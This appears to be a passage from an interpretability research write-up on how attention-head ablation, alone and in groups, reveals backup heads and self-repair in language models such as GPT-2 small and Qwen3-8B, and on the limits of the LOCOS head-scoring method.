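The design of the model also makes the first explanation more likely. In layer 0, a head's queries, keys and values depend only on the token at each position and the encoding of that position. When the model is about to answer, the head can't take the question into account or use "House" to identify Yuki as the person who lives there. It could still attend to any name and write toward it. Because the correct name occurs only in the needle, this would give the head a good LOCOS score without helping to distinguish Yuki from another character.

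The heads might still have a real effect, but one smaller than those of the ten heads patching ranked highest. Disabling the top LOCOS heads with and without the layer-0 heads would show whether they add anything.

### Disabling heads singly and in groups

Group ablation can reveal that a model depends on heads that can replace one another. If two heads can each supply "Yuki", disabling either one alone changes nothing, but disabling both loses the answer. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in GPT-2 small. Disabling the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times the summed damage of disabling each head alone.

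But removing heads as a group can't show which of them matter. Removing the 50 LOCOS heads reduced Qwen3-8B's NoLiMa score to zero, though many of them could contribute nothing. A group can also seem unimportant when its heads have opposing effects, as the supporting and suppressing heads did in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*.

Single-head tests can identify an individual head and, with patching, the information in its output. If inserting one head's output makes the model answer "Yuki", that output contains information about Yuki. A negative result is much weaker evidence, because another head may have compensated or the head may have an effect only in combination with others.

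Some tests measure the effect of removing a head when other heads have already been removed. For each head in their circuit, Wang and colleagues looked for a group of other heads whose removal made that head matter. With that group removed, every head had an effect of at least 1% of the original lead. Gong and colleagues disabled a known group first, then ranked the remaining heads by how much more damage removing them did than in the intact model. This score separated the eight backup heads from other heads with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best score calculated from the intact model. But across four kinds of head in GPT-2 small, its average rank correlation with measured self-repair was only 0.12.

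LOCOS scores heads in the intact model, so it can't distinguish a silent backup from an irrelevant head. Researchers could disable the top 20 LOCOS heads and recalculate the scores on questions the model still answers correctly. Any head whose score rises sharply would be a candidate backup. Disabling it along with the first 20 would test whether the model relies on it in their absence.
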